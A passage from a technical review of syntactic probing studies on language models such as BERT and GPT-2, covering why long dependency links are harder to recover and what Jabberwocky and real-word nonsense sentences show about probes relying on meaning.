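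The variety of a relation's heads also matters. Vigneaux and colleagues measured it with similarity-aware entropy:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's links whose head is x, and Z(x, y) is the cosine similarity of the vectors of words x and y, with negative values set to zero. Two equally frequent heads with a similarity of 0 give 1 bit, as in ordinary entropy. With a similarity of 0.8, they give only 0.15 bits, because the second word adds little variety.

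A regression over all 42 relations combined this measure with the mean and spread of the logarithm of distance. For BERT-base, these explained 74 per cent of the variation in UASL. Each additional bit of head variety was associated with a drop of 8.2 percentage points, and doubling the typical distance with a drop of about 17 points, assuming a natural logarithm. Both effects had the same sign and similar size in all five models. The variety of the dependents had no comparable effect.

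Vigneaux and colleagues concluded that how the models handle relations depends on the particular words involved, which limits how abstract the models' syntax is. The regression supports this only modestly, because relations with many kinds of heads may be harder to parse. For instance, a preposition can attach to a noun or a verb, and any parser has difficulty choosing between them. Comparing these results with an ordinary parser's accuracy on the same relations would help to separate this difficulty from a lack of abstraction.

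As a control, they repeated the analysis on the RoBERTa model trained on shuffled sentences. The effect of distance disappeared and the effect of head variety changed sign. They took this as evidence that neither effect is an artefact of the treebank or the score. But the probes recovered hardly any links from this model, so distance could not have lowered their scores much.

### Why long links are harder to recover

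Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the errors may come from the probe's training data, its linear form or the language model. All three may contribute. The probe's score understates the syntax in the vectors if its training data or linear form causes the errors, but the low accuracy on long links reflects a limitation of the language model if the errors come from there.

A probe trained on mostly short links can reduce its error by favouring nearby words. When the vectors leave the tree distance between two words uncertain, the estimate with the smallest expected absolute error is the median distance for such pairs. Nearly half of all neighbouring pairs are linked, so a small estimate makes sense for them. A 20-word sentence has 105 pairs more than five positions apart, but by Collins's percentages, fewer than one of its 19 links would join such a pair. A large estimate is therefore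 almost always better for distant words, and the probe will miss a long link unless the vectors give clear evidence of it.

Diego-Simón and colleagues recommended training probes on controlled sentences with more long and deep links, which would test this explanation directly. The evidence so far suggests that the explanation is incomplete. Only 2 per cent of the training links in the Penn Treebank connect verbs to the clauses they introduce, and many of these links are long, yet the probe recovers the long ones about as well as the short ones. The generated sentences also differ from web text in more than link length, so a probe trained on reviews and emails may do badly on "some neighbours by some boys rest" partly because such sentences are unfamiliar.

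**A linear probe on a curved representation.** The structural probe measures distance in ordinary flat space. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, tried a curved space instead. Their probe maps each word to a point inside a ball, where the distance between points x and y is

d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2|x − y|² / ((1 − |x|²)(1 − |y|²)))

The same difference in position along a radius corresponds to a larger distance near the edge. Points at 0 and 0.5 are 1.10 apart, while points at 0.45 and 0.95 are 2.69 apart. The amount of space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of words in a branching tree can grow with depth.

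The curved probe raised UUAS from 81.7 to 85.9 on layer 16 of BERT-large and from 79.8 to 83.7 on BERT-base. It was especially good at recovering relations with long links, and its advantage was larger in long sentences. As Chen and colleagues reduced the curvature towards zero, the scores approached those of the flat probe. These results are the best evidence that the structural probe misses some long links that BERT's vectors do contain.

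The curved probe may still be partly a better parser. Chen and colleagues argued against this because the probe did not improve the baselines. Its UUAS was one point lower than the flat probe's on ELMo0 and about three points lower on word positions alone. But neither baseline combines words with their positions, and the main comparison leaves out Proj0, the strongest baseline from 2019. Lack of room in flat space does not fully explain the curved probe's advantage either, since squared distances can fit any tree exactly given enough dimensions.

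The higher UUAS scores in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* seem to provide further evidence for a non-linear encoding. The best version of that probe has the same number of parameters as the structural probe, but replaces its squared distance with

2 − 2 exp(−|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² / 2σ²)

For a given matrix B, however, this number rises whenever the structural probe's distance rises. The spanning tree depends only on the order of the distances, so both probes produce the same tree from the same B. The gain must come from training that finds a better B, which a linear probe could use equally well. Like the perceptron probe's gain, it therefore shows the effect of the training goal and is not evidence that the links are stored non-linearly. The curved probe differs because its distances also depend on how far the words are from the centre.

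The probe may fail on long links because the language model's vectors lack the information. If so, a stronger probe should fail on them too. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022) compares the linear probe DepProbe with a full parser that can also adjust the language model's weights. Both became less accurate on very long links, of 150 to 250 positions, but the parser made smaller errors. Some of the difficulty therefore remains even with a much more powerful method. However, these links are extreme cases, and the reasons for errors on them may not apply to links of three or four positions.

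Attractors provide a more relevant comparison. The polar probe's errors on sentences with one prepositional phrase were somewhat less severe with BERT-large than with the left-to-right models. The probe's design and training sentences were the same, so the difference must come from the vectors. A left-to-right model computes its vector for "keys" before it reaches "are", so only the vector for "are" can reflect that "keys" is its subject. In BERT, both vectors can. This limits where a left-to-right model can store the information, but does not mean that it has analysed the sentence incorrectly.

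Overall scores also do not rise consistently with model size. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, scored only 0.7 UUAS points higher than the much smaller GPT-2, and lower than BERT-base. If the probe did poorly on long links mainly because the language model was too weak, we would expect GPT-J to have a clearer advantage.

The choice of layer may add to the problem. Diego-Simón and colleagues used layer 16 because it gave the best trees on average, but most of the links in that average are short. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers of BERT-base were better at recovering long links. A test at a single layer can therefore miss long links that the model represents in other layers.

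## The Jabberwocky experiment

Ordinary sentences contain clues from meaning as well as from grammar. In "She ate the soup with a spoon", a reader connects "spoon" with "ate" because people eat soup with spoons. In "She ate the soup with a garnish", "with a garnish" goes with "soup", although the word order and parts of speech are the same. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested whether probes rely on such clues by running them on sentences that keep their grammar but have meaningless content words.

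### Grammatical form and meaning

The test relies on a distinction between grammatical form and meaning, which Noam Chomsky defended in 1957 with these two sentences:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" makes sense, but any speaker of English can tell that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky observed that people read the first with normal sentence intonation and the second as a string of unrelated words, and that they remember the first much more easily. A sentence can also be easy to understand but ungrammatical, such as "The child seems sleeping." Chomsky concluded that grammar is independent of meaning.

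"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" has an ordinary dependency tree. "Ideas" is the head of "colorless" and "green", and "sleep" is the head of "ideas" and "furiously". "Clever young children learn quickly" has the same tree, so a system that relied on grammar alone should do equally well on both.

Chomsky also thought that statistics could not separate his two sentences. Presumably nobody had ever used either one, so a statistical model would treat both as equally remote from English. In 2000 Fernando Pereira showed that this was wrong, at least for this pair. He fitted a simple statistical model to newspaper text, and under that model the first sentence was about 200,000 times more probable than the second. A model trained only on text can therefore learn something about grammatical form that carries over to nonsense.

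Lewis Carroll had produced another kind of nonsense in 1871, in the poem "Jabberwocky". It begins "'Twas brillig, and the slithy toves / Did gyre and gimble in the wabe". Carroll invented most of the content words but kept English function words, endings and word order. "Toves" must be a plural noun, because it follows "the slithy" and ends in -s, and "gyre" and "gimble" must be verbs, because they follow "did". In the book, Alice cannot work out what the poem is about, but she is sure that "somebody killed something". (She has some help from ordinary words such as "slain" and "dead".)

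The words in Chomsky's nonsense sentence each have a meaning, and the meanings clash. "Green" and "ideas" appear in many sensible sentences in a language model's training data, and the model's vectors for them reflect that. Carroll's invented words have no such history, so a Jabberwocky sentence removes more of the meaning than a nonsense sentence made of real words does. It also contains strings of letters that appear rarely or never in the training data.

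Linguists disagree about how cleanly Jabberwocky sentences isolate syntax. Ramchand, in *Jabberwocky, the Beast that Tames the Beast?*, describes a brain-imaging study that compared them with scrambled lists of real words. Both activated the brain's language regions to an intermediate degree, with no reliable difference between them. If Jabberwocky sentences engaged pure syntax, one would expect their activation to differ from that of lists without sentence structure. Ramchand interprets the result to mean that syntax exists but needs content to work on.

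The imaging evidence has weaknesses, some of which Ramchand points out. The scrambled lists still contained pronouns, prepositions and auxiliary verbs, which may trigger some syntactic processing on their own. Readers of a Jabberwocky sentence may also treat a pseudoword as a misspelling and search their memory for the real word. Pseudowords may also carry some meaning. De Varda, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Meaning Beyond Lexicality*, mention recent studies that associate specific patterns of meaning with strings like "knackets" and "spechy".

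### Parsers without words

Kasai and Frank ran a similar test on a parser in *Jabberwocky Parsing* (2019), two years before the probing experiment. Their parser received two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its part of speech. They trained it on Wall Street Journal text from the Penn Treebank and then set the word vectors in the test sentences to zero, as if the parser had never seen the words. They kept the part-of-speech tags, which distinguish, for example, singular from plural nouns.

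Some loss is unavoidable in such a test. Without the words "spoon" and "garnish", nothing in the soup sentence determines where the last phrase belongs, so the treebank's tree is only one of two reasonable answers. Kasai and Frank therefore also trained parsers that never had the missing words in the first place, to find out how much the remaining information allows. They reported the labelled attachment score, the percentage of words for which the parser finds both the correct head and the correct relation:

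| Training | Ordinary text | Content words blank | All words blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 92.3 | 82.1 | 39.1 |
| Tags and function words only | 88.1 | 88.1 | 39.8 |
| Tags only | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| All words, each blank 20% of the time | 92.6 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| All words, content words blank 75% of the time | 92.1 | 90.7 | 34.0 |

The usual parser lost 10.2 points when only the content words were blanked out. It still had the function words and all the tags, yet it did worse than a parser trained on tags alone. Kasai and Frank concluded that parsers depend too heavily on particular words, at least when trained in the usual way.

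The last two rows show the effect of word dropout, the blanking of random words during training. When content words were blanked three quarters of the time, the parser lost almost nothing on ordinary text and scored 90.7 on sentences without content words. Removing content words now lowered its score by 1.4 points instead of 10.2. Most of the original loss therefore came from how the parser had learned its task, since the sentences contained enough information for a much better parse. But this parser always received correct part-of-speech tags, whereas a probe has to find any such information in the language model's vectors.

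Kasai and Frank also tried real-word nonsense sentences, replacing each content word with a random frequent word that had the same tag. The usual parser scored 81.3, slightly less than with blanks. They attributed such differences to verbs in impossible positions, as in "it stays the shuttle", where "stay" has an object it cannot take. Results from a parser trained with 20 per cent word dropout support this explanation. For indirect objects, such as "me" in "book me a flight", its F1 score was 28.6 with random words and 62.5 with blanks. When Kasai and Frank changed every word, including the function words, the usual parser did better with random words than with blanks, scoring 56.3 and 39.1 respectively.

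It is not known how well people would parse this material. A reviewer pointed out that financial news is more complex than Carroll's verse, so people might parse a Jabberwocky version of it less well than they parse the poem. Kasai and Frank left this question to future work.

### Making the sentences

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell needed words that look English, mean nothing and can take English endings. They started from the ARC Nonword Database, which Rastle, Harrington and Coltheart based on a model of the sounds and spellings that English allows in one-syllable words, as described in *358,534 Nonwords*. Of its entries, 48,534 sound like real words when read aloud. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used items from a selection that was filtered from the database, then checked by hand for plausibility, for an earlier doctoral thesis on how people process novel words.

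They then added endings with hand-written rules, assuming that every pseudoword is regular, and got 1,361 different word forms. Many of these forms have more than one grammatical use, as regular English words do. For example, if "blape" is both a noun and a verb, "blapes" can be the plural noun or the verb form in "she blapes". Counting each use separately, they had 2,377 items.

The sentences came from the test portion of the English Web Treebank, a Universal Dependencies treebank. A random pseudoword replaced a word whenever one with the same fine-grained part of speech was available. These are the categories they list:

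| Part of speech | Forms | Example with "blape" or "blapy" |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | singular, plural | a blape, two blapes |
| Verb | infinitive, third person singular present, other present, present participle | to blape, she blapes, they blape, blaping |
| Adjective and adverb | plain, comparative, superlative | blapy, blapier, blapiest |

Articles, pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions stayed as they were. Matching the fine-grained category preserves agreement. If each noun is replaced by one of the same number, "the keys to the cabinet are big" still has a plural subject and a singular attractor.

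Their published example starts from the treebank sentence "I enjoyed your presentations very much". The Jabberwocky version is "I povicated your briticists very much", and its tree is the same:

| Relation | Link in the original | Link in the Jabberwocky sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | I – enjoyed | I – povicated |
| Object | presentations – enjoyed | briticists – povicated |
| Possessive | your – presentations | your – briticists |
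| Adverb with verb | much – enjoyed | much – povicated |
| Adverb with adverb | very – much | very – much |

A reader can find these links without knowing what "povicate" or "briticist" means. "I" has the form and position of a subject, -ed marks a verb, and "your" needs a noun.

The example doesn't quite fit the description of the method. "Povicated" is a past form, but the list of verb categories does not include the past tense. "Very" and "much" remain, although the list includes plain adverbs. This makes it hard to tell what share of the content words the pseudowords replaced. Any meaningful words left over would make the test less strict than its name suggests.

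The design is strong mainly because it compares each sentence with a nonsense version of itself. Both versions have the same length, tree and distances between linked words, so the nonsense version is not harder in any of the ways that make long or deeply nested sentences difficult for probes. In the example, simply linking each word to the next gets three of the five links right (60 per cent) in both versions.

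Arps and colleagues later objected that experiments of this kind do not guarantee grammatical sentences, because they do not control which arguments a verb takes. The objection is more serious for real words than for pseudowords. "It stays the shuttle" is ungrammatical because "stay" cannot take an object, but "povicate" has no established use, so a reader who sees it with an object assumes it can take one.

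### Training on ordinary text

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained a structural probe and a perceptron probe on each of three language models: the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, all with 24 layers. They trained the probes only on ordinary sentences, then tested them on sentences containing pseudowords.

The three models divide text into pieces differently, so the pieces did not always match the treebank's words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell merged two treebank words in the tree when a model treated them as one. When a model split a word, they used the vector of its first piece, unlike Hewitt and Manning, who averaged the vectors of the pieces. They also removed sentences they could not easily align, which left 9,444 for training, 1,400 for choosing between settings and 1,398 for the test.

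For each model, they tried every fourth layer from 0 to 24 and kept the one with the lowest loss on the 1,400 ordinary sentences. They also tried ten random combinations of learning rate, dropout and number of rows in the probe's matrix. They therefore chose the layers and settings that worked best on meaningful text, and another layer might have given better trees for Jabberwocky sentences.

The comparison included probes on layer 0 of each model and on FastText vectors joined to BERT's position vectors. FastText builds its vectors partly from sequences of letters within words, so it can give "povicated" a vector that reflects the word's ending. This makes the FastText baseline harder to beat on pseudowords than one that treats every unknown word alike.

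Hall Maudslay and Cotterell stated in advance that if the probes really extract syntax, they should do as well on the Jabberwocky sentences as on the originals.

### Results

Every probe trained on the three language models did worse on the Jabberwocky sentences. The perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points, or about three links in a 20-word sentence.

All three models still beat every baseline on this score. BERT led FastText with positions by 20.4 points, or about four links in such a sentence. Most of the words no longer had meanings that could help, and the baseline also had access to the words' forms and positions, so the remaining lead must come from what BERT does with the rest of the sentence. This is the experiment's best evidence that a substantial part of the probe's success does not depend on meaning.

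The structural probe gave a less favourable picture. Its results use DSpr, with the Majority tree as the reference point:

| Model | Lead on ordinary sentences | Lead on Jabberwocky sentences | Share of the lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 | 53% |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 | 77% |

On the Jabberwocky sentences, the GPT-2 probe lost its lead over the chain of neighbouring words, with a DSpr of 0.580 compared with 0.584 for the chain. The difference is negligible, but a probe on a trained language model ought to do clearly better than the chain.

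Whether GPT-2 passes the Jabberwocky test depends on the probe. Its vectors do no better than the chain under the structural probe, but they yield more correct links than any baseline under the perceptron probe. GPT-2's vectors must therefore contain some information about the tree that the structural probe's distances do not show.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the perceptron probe only on UUAS and the structural probe only on DSpr. The perceptron probe's score seems to fall more, and they describe the effect as most pronounced for that probe, but because the metrics differ, the results do not show that it depends more on meaning.

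### What the 53 per cent measures

The abstract reports that BERT's lead falls by 53 per cent. It is easy to misread this as a fall of 53 per cent in BERT's score, or as a sign that half of what the probe finds is meaning. The calculation is

(0.078 − 0.037) / 0.078 = 0.53

Both numbers are BERT's leads over the Majority tree. That tree ignores the words, so it scores the same on both test sets, and the change in the lead comes entirely from the 0.041 drop in BERT's DSpr.

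If the Majority tree has a DSpr of 0.600, BERT's score would fall from 0.678 to 0.637, a loss of only 6 per cent. The actual loss is unlikely to be much larger. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell write that GPT-2 did worse than "even" the chain, which implies that the Majority tree scored at least 0.584. BERT would then have scored at least 0.662 on ordinary sentences, and the drop of 0.041 would be at most 6.2 per cent of its score.

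The percentage also depends on the baseline. With the same assumed score of 0.600 for the Majority tree, BERT's lead over the chain would fall from 0.094 to 0.053, or by 44 per cent. With the same BERT scores, a weaker baseline would make the percentage loss smaller still.

BERT's lead is still the more relevant figure, because a tree chosen only by sentence length already reaches most of BERT's DSpr, and only the difference can be evidence about the model. That difference was small even on ordinary sentences, and it roughly halved when the words lost their meaning. But the 53 per cent figure describes the change in this small difference, and it does not mean that BERT's representation is half syntactic and half semantic.

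### What Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argued that existing probes use cues from meaning to predict trees and so fail to isolate syntax, and that "they should not be cited to support claims *about* syntax".

"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" does not conclude that BERT is still as good at syntax as people had assumed, or that one can no longer say language models encode syntax: "We do not use our results to make either claim." The lower scores might be due to a weakness in the probes, not the models. The paper does acknowledge at the end that earlier probing studies may have overestimated BERT's syntactic abilities.

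Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's argument depends on the purpose of a probe. A parser can use meaning, because its users want correct trees for real sentences and do not mind how it finds them. Researchers also already knew that BERT's vectors make parsers more accurate, so a probe that only confirmed this would add nothing. But probing studies are meant to support the scientific claim that a model has learned syntax, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell held that this claim has to use the linguists' definition, in which grammatical form is separate from meaning. Researchers who test which words a model predicts in a gap had long taken care to separate the two.

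The experiment supports the call for caution better than it supports the explanation that the probe uses meaning. Scores fell even though the pseudowords left the trees unchanged, so a probe's success on ordinary text depends on something else that the pseudowords changed. Meaning is the obvious candidate, but unfamiliar words may also have disrupted the language model's processing. If the model built worse trees for sentences full of unknown words, a probe that faithfully recovered those trees would also score lower, without using meaning at all.

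To judge the models fairly, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell recommended both training and testing probes on Jabberwocky sentences, so that a probe could not learn to rely on meaning. They did not have enough pseudowords to do this, and suggested that others build artificial treebanks designed to contain as few statistical shortcuts as possible.

Kasai and Frank's parser results suggest that training a probe on Jabberwocky sentences could recover much of the lost performance, since training with missing words removed most of their parser's drop. However, a probe has less room to adapt. Kasai and Frank's training changed the entire parser, including the layers that combine the words of a sentence. Training a probe changes only its matrix, so the language model it reads from would still be one trained on real words.

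## Real words in sentences that make no sense

Jabberwocky sentences remove both meaning and familiar words, so either loss could explain a probe's lower score. Nonsense sentences made of real words help separate the two, because the language model could learn in training how those words combine with others. If a probe fails on these sentences, unfamiliar words cannot be the cause. However, real words keep their meanings, so a careless choice of words can produce a sentence that makes sense.

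### Agreement in nonsense sentences

Researchers first used such sentences to test a model's predictions, without a probe. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, studied recurrent language models trained on Wikipedia. They took treebank sentences in which one word must agree in number with an earlier one, with at least three words in between. For each sentence they made nine nonsense versions, replacing every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical features. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model passed if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find".

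These are the percentages it got right, with those of a simple statistical model that counts sequences of up to five words:

| Language | Original sentences | Recurrent model, ordinary | Recurrent model, nonsense | Five-word counts, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

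The recurrent model kept most of its accuracy, while short word sequences were of little use on the nonsense sentences.

Gulordava and colleagues also gave the Italian sentences to native speakers, who chose the right form 94.5 per cent of the time in ordinary sentences and 88.4 per cent in nonsense. Their accuracy fell by 6.1 points, compared with 6.6 for the model. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell expected a probe that extracts syntax to lose no accuracy on nonsense, but Italian speakers would fail that standard too. Some of the nonsense sentences had become ambiguous. In the Italian for "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", the speakers' and the model's answers both made "pedestrian" agree with "rules", whereas the original tree attaches it to "orchard".

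The English result is the weakest of the four, since it rests on 41 sentences and two constructions. After the word substitutions, accuracy fell from 89.6 to 68.7 per cent when a clause stood between subject and verb, but rose from 67.5 to 82.5 per cent for two verbs joined by a word like "and". The rise apparently occurred because the substitutions removed ambiguous words such as "need", which can be a noun or a verb.

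Later tests of predictions were less favourable. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) generated nonsense sentences from fixed templates, and BERT handled agreement in them only when the template was simple, according to a summary by Arps and colleagues. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) tested priming, the tendency to expect a construction again after seeing it once. Nonsense sentences such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate" tended to make the next sentence more probable whether or not it shared their structure. The study concluded that the model's encoding of structure depends partly on plausibility.

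### Choosing unrelated words

*The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron* (Chervenak, 2025), a student paper from the University of Maryland, applied the idea to the structural probe itself, using Hewitt and Manning's code. The sentences came from CCGbank, a version of the Penn Treebank annotated with Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG). CCG gives each word a category based on what it combines with. In "The company is being acquired", for instance, "acquired" has the category of a passive verb that needs a noun phrase on its left.

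Chervenak replaced content words with words that occur elsewhere in the corpus under the same Penn Treebank tag and CCG category. This is stricter than matching parts of speech, because transitive and intransitive verbs have different CCG categories. Chervenak generated ten candidate versions of each sentence and used the one whose words were least related for the test.

The measure of relatedness was the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which compares how often two words occur in the same sentence with how often they would do so by chance. Sort all sentences into four groups, depending on whether they contain both words, only the first, only the second or neither. If k is the number of sentences in a group and e is the number expected if the words occurred independently, then

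LLR = 2 Σ k ln(k / e)

where the sum runs over the four groups. Take a corpus of 1,000 sentences:

| Sentences containing each word | Sentences containing both | LLR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 35.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.002 |

When a sentence had several new words, Chervenak scored each candidate by the highest LLR of any pair and chose the candidate with the lowest score. In the example, "company" and "acquired" had an LLR of 6.56. "The itinerary is being revised" scored 1.37, "The snafu is being suggested" 0.79 and "The freezer is being adjourned" 0.02, so Chervenak chose the last one.

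The last row of the table suggests that this method has the side effect of favouring rare words, since two rare words get a very low LLR simply because there is little evidence about them. "Snafu" is more common in a language model's training data than "povicate" but less common than "company", so the method may bring back a little of the unfamiliarity that real words were meant to remove.

Chervenak corrected simple errors of agreement and capitalization, ran each new sentence through spaCy, a widely used automatic parser, and dropped any sentence whose parse did not match the original sentence's correct tree. Because spaCy recovered the tree of every sentence that remained, the words and their order must contain enough information to find it.

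Two native speakers with experience in diagramming sentences then rated 80 pairs of original and substituted sentences for structural similarity on a five-point scale. Chervenak mixed in mismatched pairs to check that the raters were paying attention. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Both raters accepted 68 of the 80 pairs.

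### A large drop for the structural probe

These are the probe's UUAS scores on BERT:

| Test sentences | Original | Nonsense | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 that passed the spaCy filter | 76.4 | 52.4 | 24.0 |
| 68 that both raters accepted | 78.2 | 56.6 | 21.6 |

The drop is nearly as large for the sentences that the raters had checked, so substitution errors that a rater would notice explain little of it. There are only 68 of these sentences, but if they average 20 words, they contain about 1,300 links. Chance could hardly produce a drop of 21.6 points in a sample of that size, though it could easily produce the 2.4-point difference between the two rows.

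The probe's score of 52.4 is very low. A baseline that joins each word to the next scored 48.9 on the Penn Treebank test set in 2019. If that baseline does about as well on Chervenak's sentences, the probe lost nearly all of its lead over it.

Nouns, verbs and adjectives are open classes, to which speakers freely add new words, while articles and prepositions are closed classes. Chervenak also found that, among relations with at least 100 links in the test data, those that join two open-class words lost more accuracy than those that join an open-class word to a closed-class one (p = 0.041). A probe that relies on meaning would be expected to show this pattern, since "chef" and "baked" are related in meaning and "the" and "chef" are not.

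The difference may also arise because links between articles and nouns are usually short, which helps the probe whatever the words mean. Separating the two explanations would require comparing links of equal length.

The probe became worse at linking articles to nouns, which Chervenak did not expect. In one original sentence it correctly linked "a" to "share", but after the substitution it linked "a" to "$14". An article's meaning gives almost no hint about which noun it belongs to, so losing such hints cannot easily explain this error. Other mistakes were near misses. In one sentence the probe should have linked the verb "repaired" to its subject "buddy", but linked it to the neighbouring word "of". Chervenak suggests that the probe may still have found the subject phrase and only picked the wrong word in it.

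Chervenak concluded that a significant part of Hewitt and Manning's result comes from what the model has learned about how English words are related in meaning. One argument was that the 24-point drop is larger than the drop with pseudowords, where Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found in 2021 that BERT's UUAS fell from 78.9 to 67.1. But those figures come from the perceptron probe on web text, while Chervenak used the structural probe on newspaper text. Chervenak justified the comparison by saying the two probes had given similar results in 2021, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had scored them on different measures. The 24-point drop is striking, but it comes from one student paper with a small checked set, and it does not show that real-word nonsense is harder for a probe than pseudowords.

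### Smaller drops in other studies

The nonsense treebanks of Arps and colleagues, which cover five languages, led to much smaller losses. Their method replaces a content word only with one that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same relations to its own dependents. Further rules repair details such as "a" and "an". They trained DepProbe on ordinary sentences and tested it on both kinds. The table gives the percentage of words for which it found the correct head with multilingual BERT, and its lead over the same probe on layer 0:

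| Language | Ordinary | Nonsense | Lead over layer 0, ordinary | Lead over layer 0, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 55.8 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| English | 74.2 | 70.4 | 28.6 | 28.3 |
| French | 76.0 | 71.6 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| German | 84.4 | 81.0 | 34.7 | 36.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 72.2 | 28.8 | 28.9 |

The deeper layers' lead over layer 0 hardly changes, because layer 0 loses about as much as they do. So in these treebanks, context adds almost as much to the probe's score when the sentences make no sense. The left-to-right model mGPT lost more, from 5.4 points in Russian to 12.6 in Arabic.

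The English drop of 3.8 points is less than a sixth of Chervenak's. Nobody has tested both sets of sentences with the same probe to find out why, but two likely reasons are that the studies used different probes, models and scores, and that the treebanks keep more of the original words. In English, Arps and colleagues replaced 83 to 86 per cent of the nouns, names, adjectives and adverbs, but only 59 per cent of the verbs, because few verbs share exactly the same set of dependents. They also chose replacements at random, without looking for unrelated words.

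The results depend a good deal on how closely a replacement word has to match the original. When Arps and colleagues matched only the part of speech and kept their language-specific rules, the English score fell to 66.0 instead of 70.4. They also had two people judge 39 English sentences from each of two methods. On average, the raters found 78 per cent of the treebank's sentences grammatical, but only 36 per cent of those made by Gulordava and colleagues' method, which ignores what kind of object or clause a verb can take.

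An earlier study by some of the same researchers comes closest to Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's recommendation of training probes on nonsense as well as testing them on it. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) used constituency trees, which group words into nested phrases instead of linking them in pairs. For each pair of neighbouring words, linear classifiers predicted which kind of phrase contains both and how deep it lies in the tree, and a program built the full tree from these predictions.

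They replaced either a third or two thirds of all words in the Penn Treebank, function words included. "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V., the Dutch publishing group" became "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills, each Dutch publishing group". The scores are F1 for complete labelled trees, and the random BERT has trained word vectors below random layers:

| Training text | Test text | RoBERTa | BERT | Random BERT |
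|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 82.6 | 80.4 | 51.4 |
| One third replaced | Ordinary | 80.9 | 77.7 | 49.6 |
| One third replaced | One third replaced | 77.8 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| Two thirds replaced | Ordinary | 78.3 | 74.6 | 48.0 |
| Two thirds replaced | Two thirds replaced | 72.8 | 69.6 | 44.7 |

A probe trained on text with two thirds of its words replaced has little chance to learn which words go together in meaning. Yet for RoBERTa, such a probe scored only 4.3 points lower on ordinary sentences than one trained on ordinary text. BERT kept about 86 per cent of its lead over the random network on scrambled text, where it led by 24.9 points, compared with 29.1 on ordinary text.

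For RoBERTa, the same probe scored 5.5 points higher on ordinary text than on scrambled text. Arps and colleagues suggested that the probe may still use meaning, or that some of the scrambled sentences may be ungrammatical (one contains "did rejected"), but their design cannot separate these explanations. They also did not train a probe on ordinary text and test it on scrambled text, as Chervenak did, so the sizes of the drops in the two studies cannot be compared directly.

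Arps and colleagues also claimed that different neurons (single numbers in the vectors) capture syntax and meaning. When they trained classifiers to find the boundaries of short phrases, only 21 per cent of the top tenth of neurons for ordinary text were also in the top tenth for text with two thirds of its words replaced. But the top tenths for the two versions with replaced words shared only 27 per cent of their neurons, so much of the difference may just be instability in the ranking.

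The smallest drop in accuracy comes from a probe that does not recover trees. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, averaged the vectors of grammatical and of ungrammatical sentences and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They fitted it on plausible sentences and tested it on implausible ones, in which verbs have subjects or objects of the wrong kind. Across 25 models, accuracy fell by an average of 1.06 points, and by 4.34 in the worst case. The probe was not very accurate to begin with, averaging 66.6 per cent on English in the five strongest models, compared with 50 for guessing. A model's vectors could also encode whether a sentence is grammatical without encoding which word depends on which, so this result supports a separation of grammar from meaning more than it supports the structural probe.

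### Shuffling words within a tag

A simpler way to make nonsense is to let the words of a text change places. In Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, the procedure has four steps:

1. Let spaCy give every word a fine-grained tag, such as "plural noun" or "past-tense verb".
2. Collect all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a batch of text, with a separate pool for each tag.
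3. Shuffle each pool.
4. Put the words back, so that each position gets a different word with the same tag, and copy the original capitalization.

Function words, punctuation and word order stay the same. Since the content words only change places, the text keeps roughly the same vocabulary and word frequencies, and the method does not favour rare words as Chervenak's selection does. It needs no treebank, so it can produce as much text as needed. Shuffling a treebank would also provide the nonsense training data that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell lacked.

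Mita and colleagues trained some language models on ordinary web text and others on a shuffled version of it, then compared their prediction errors. Shuffling increased the error less for models that had first trained briefly on an artificial language with explicit markers of sentence structure than for models that had first trained on one made of interleaved brackets. They did not use the shuffled text to test probes.

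They call the result Jabberwocky text, although all its words are real, and claim that fine-grained tags guarantee well-formed sentences. This claim is too strong, since raters in the study by Arps and colleagues rejected most English sentences made in much the same way. Without a check like Chervenak's, anyone who used this method on a probe could not tell whether it failed because the sentences were nonsense or because they were ungrammatical.

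### Whether the sentences lack meaning

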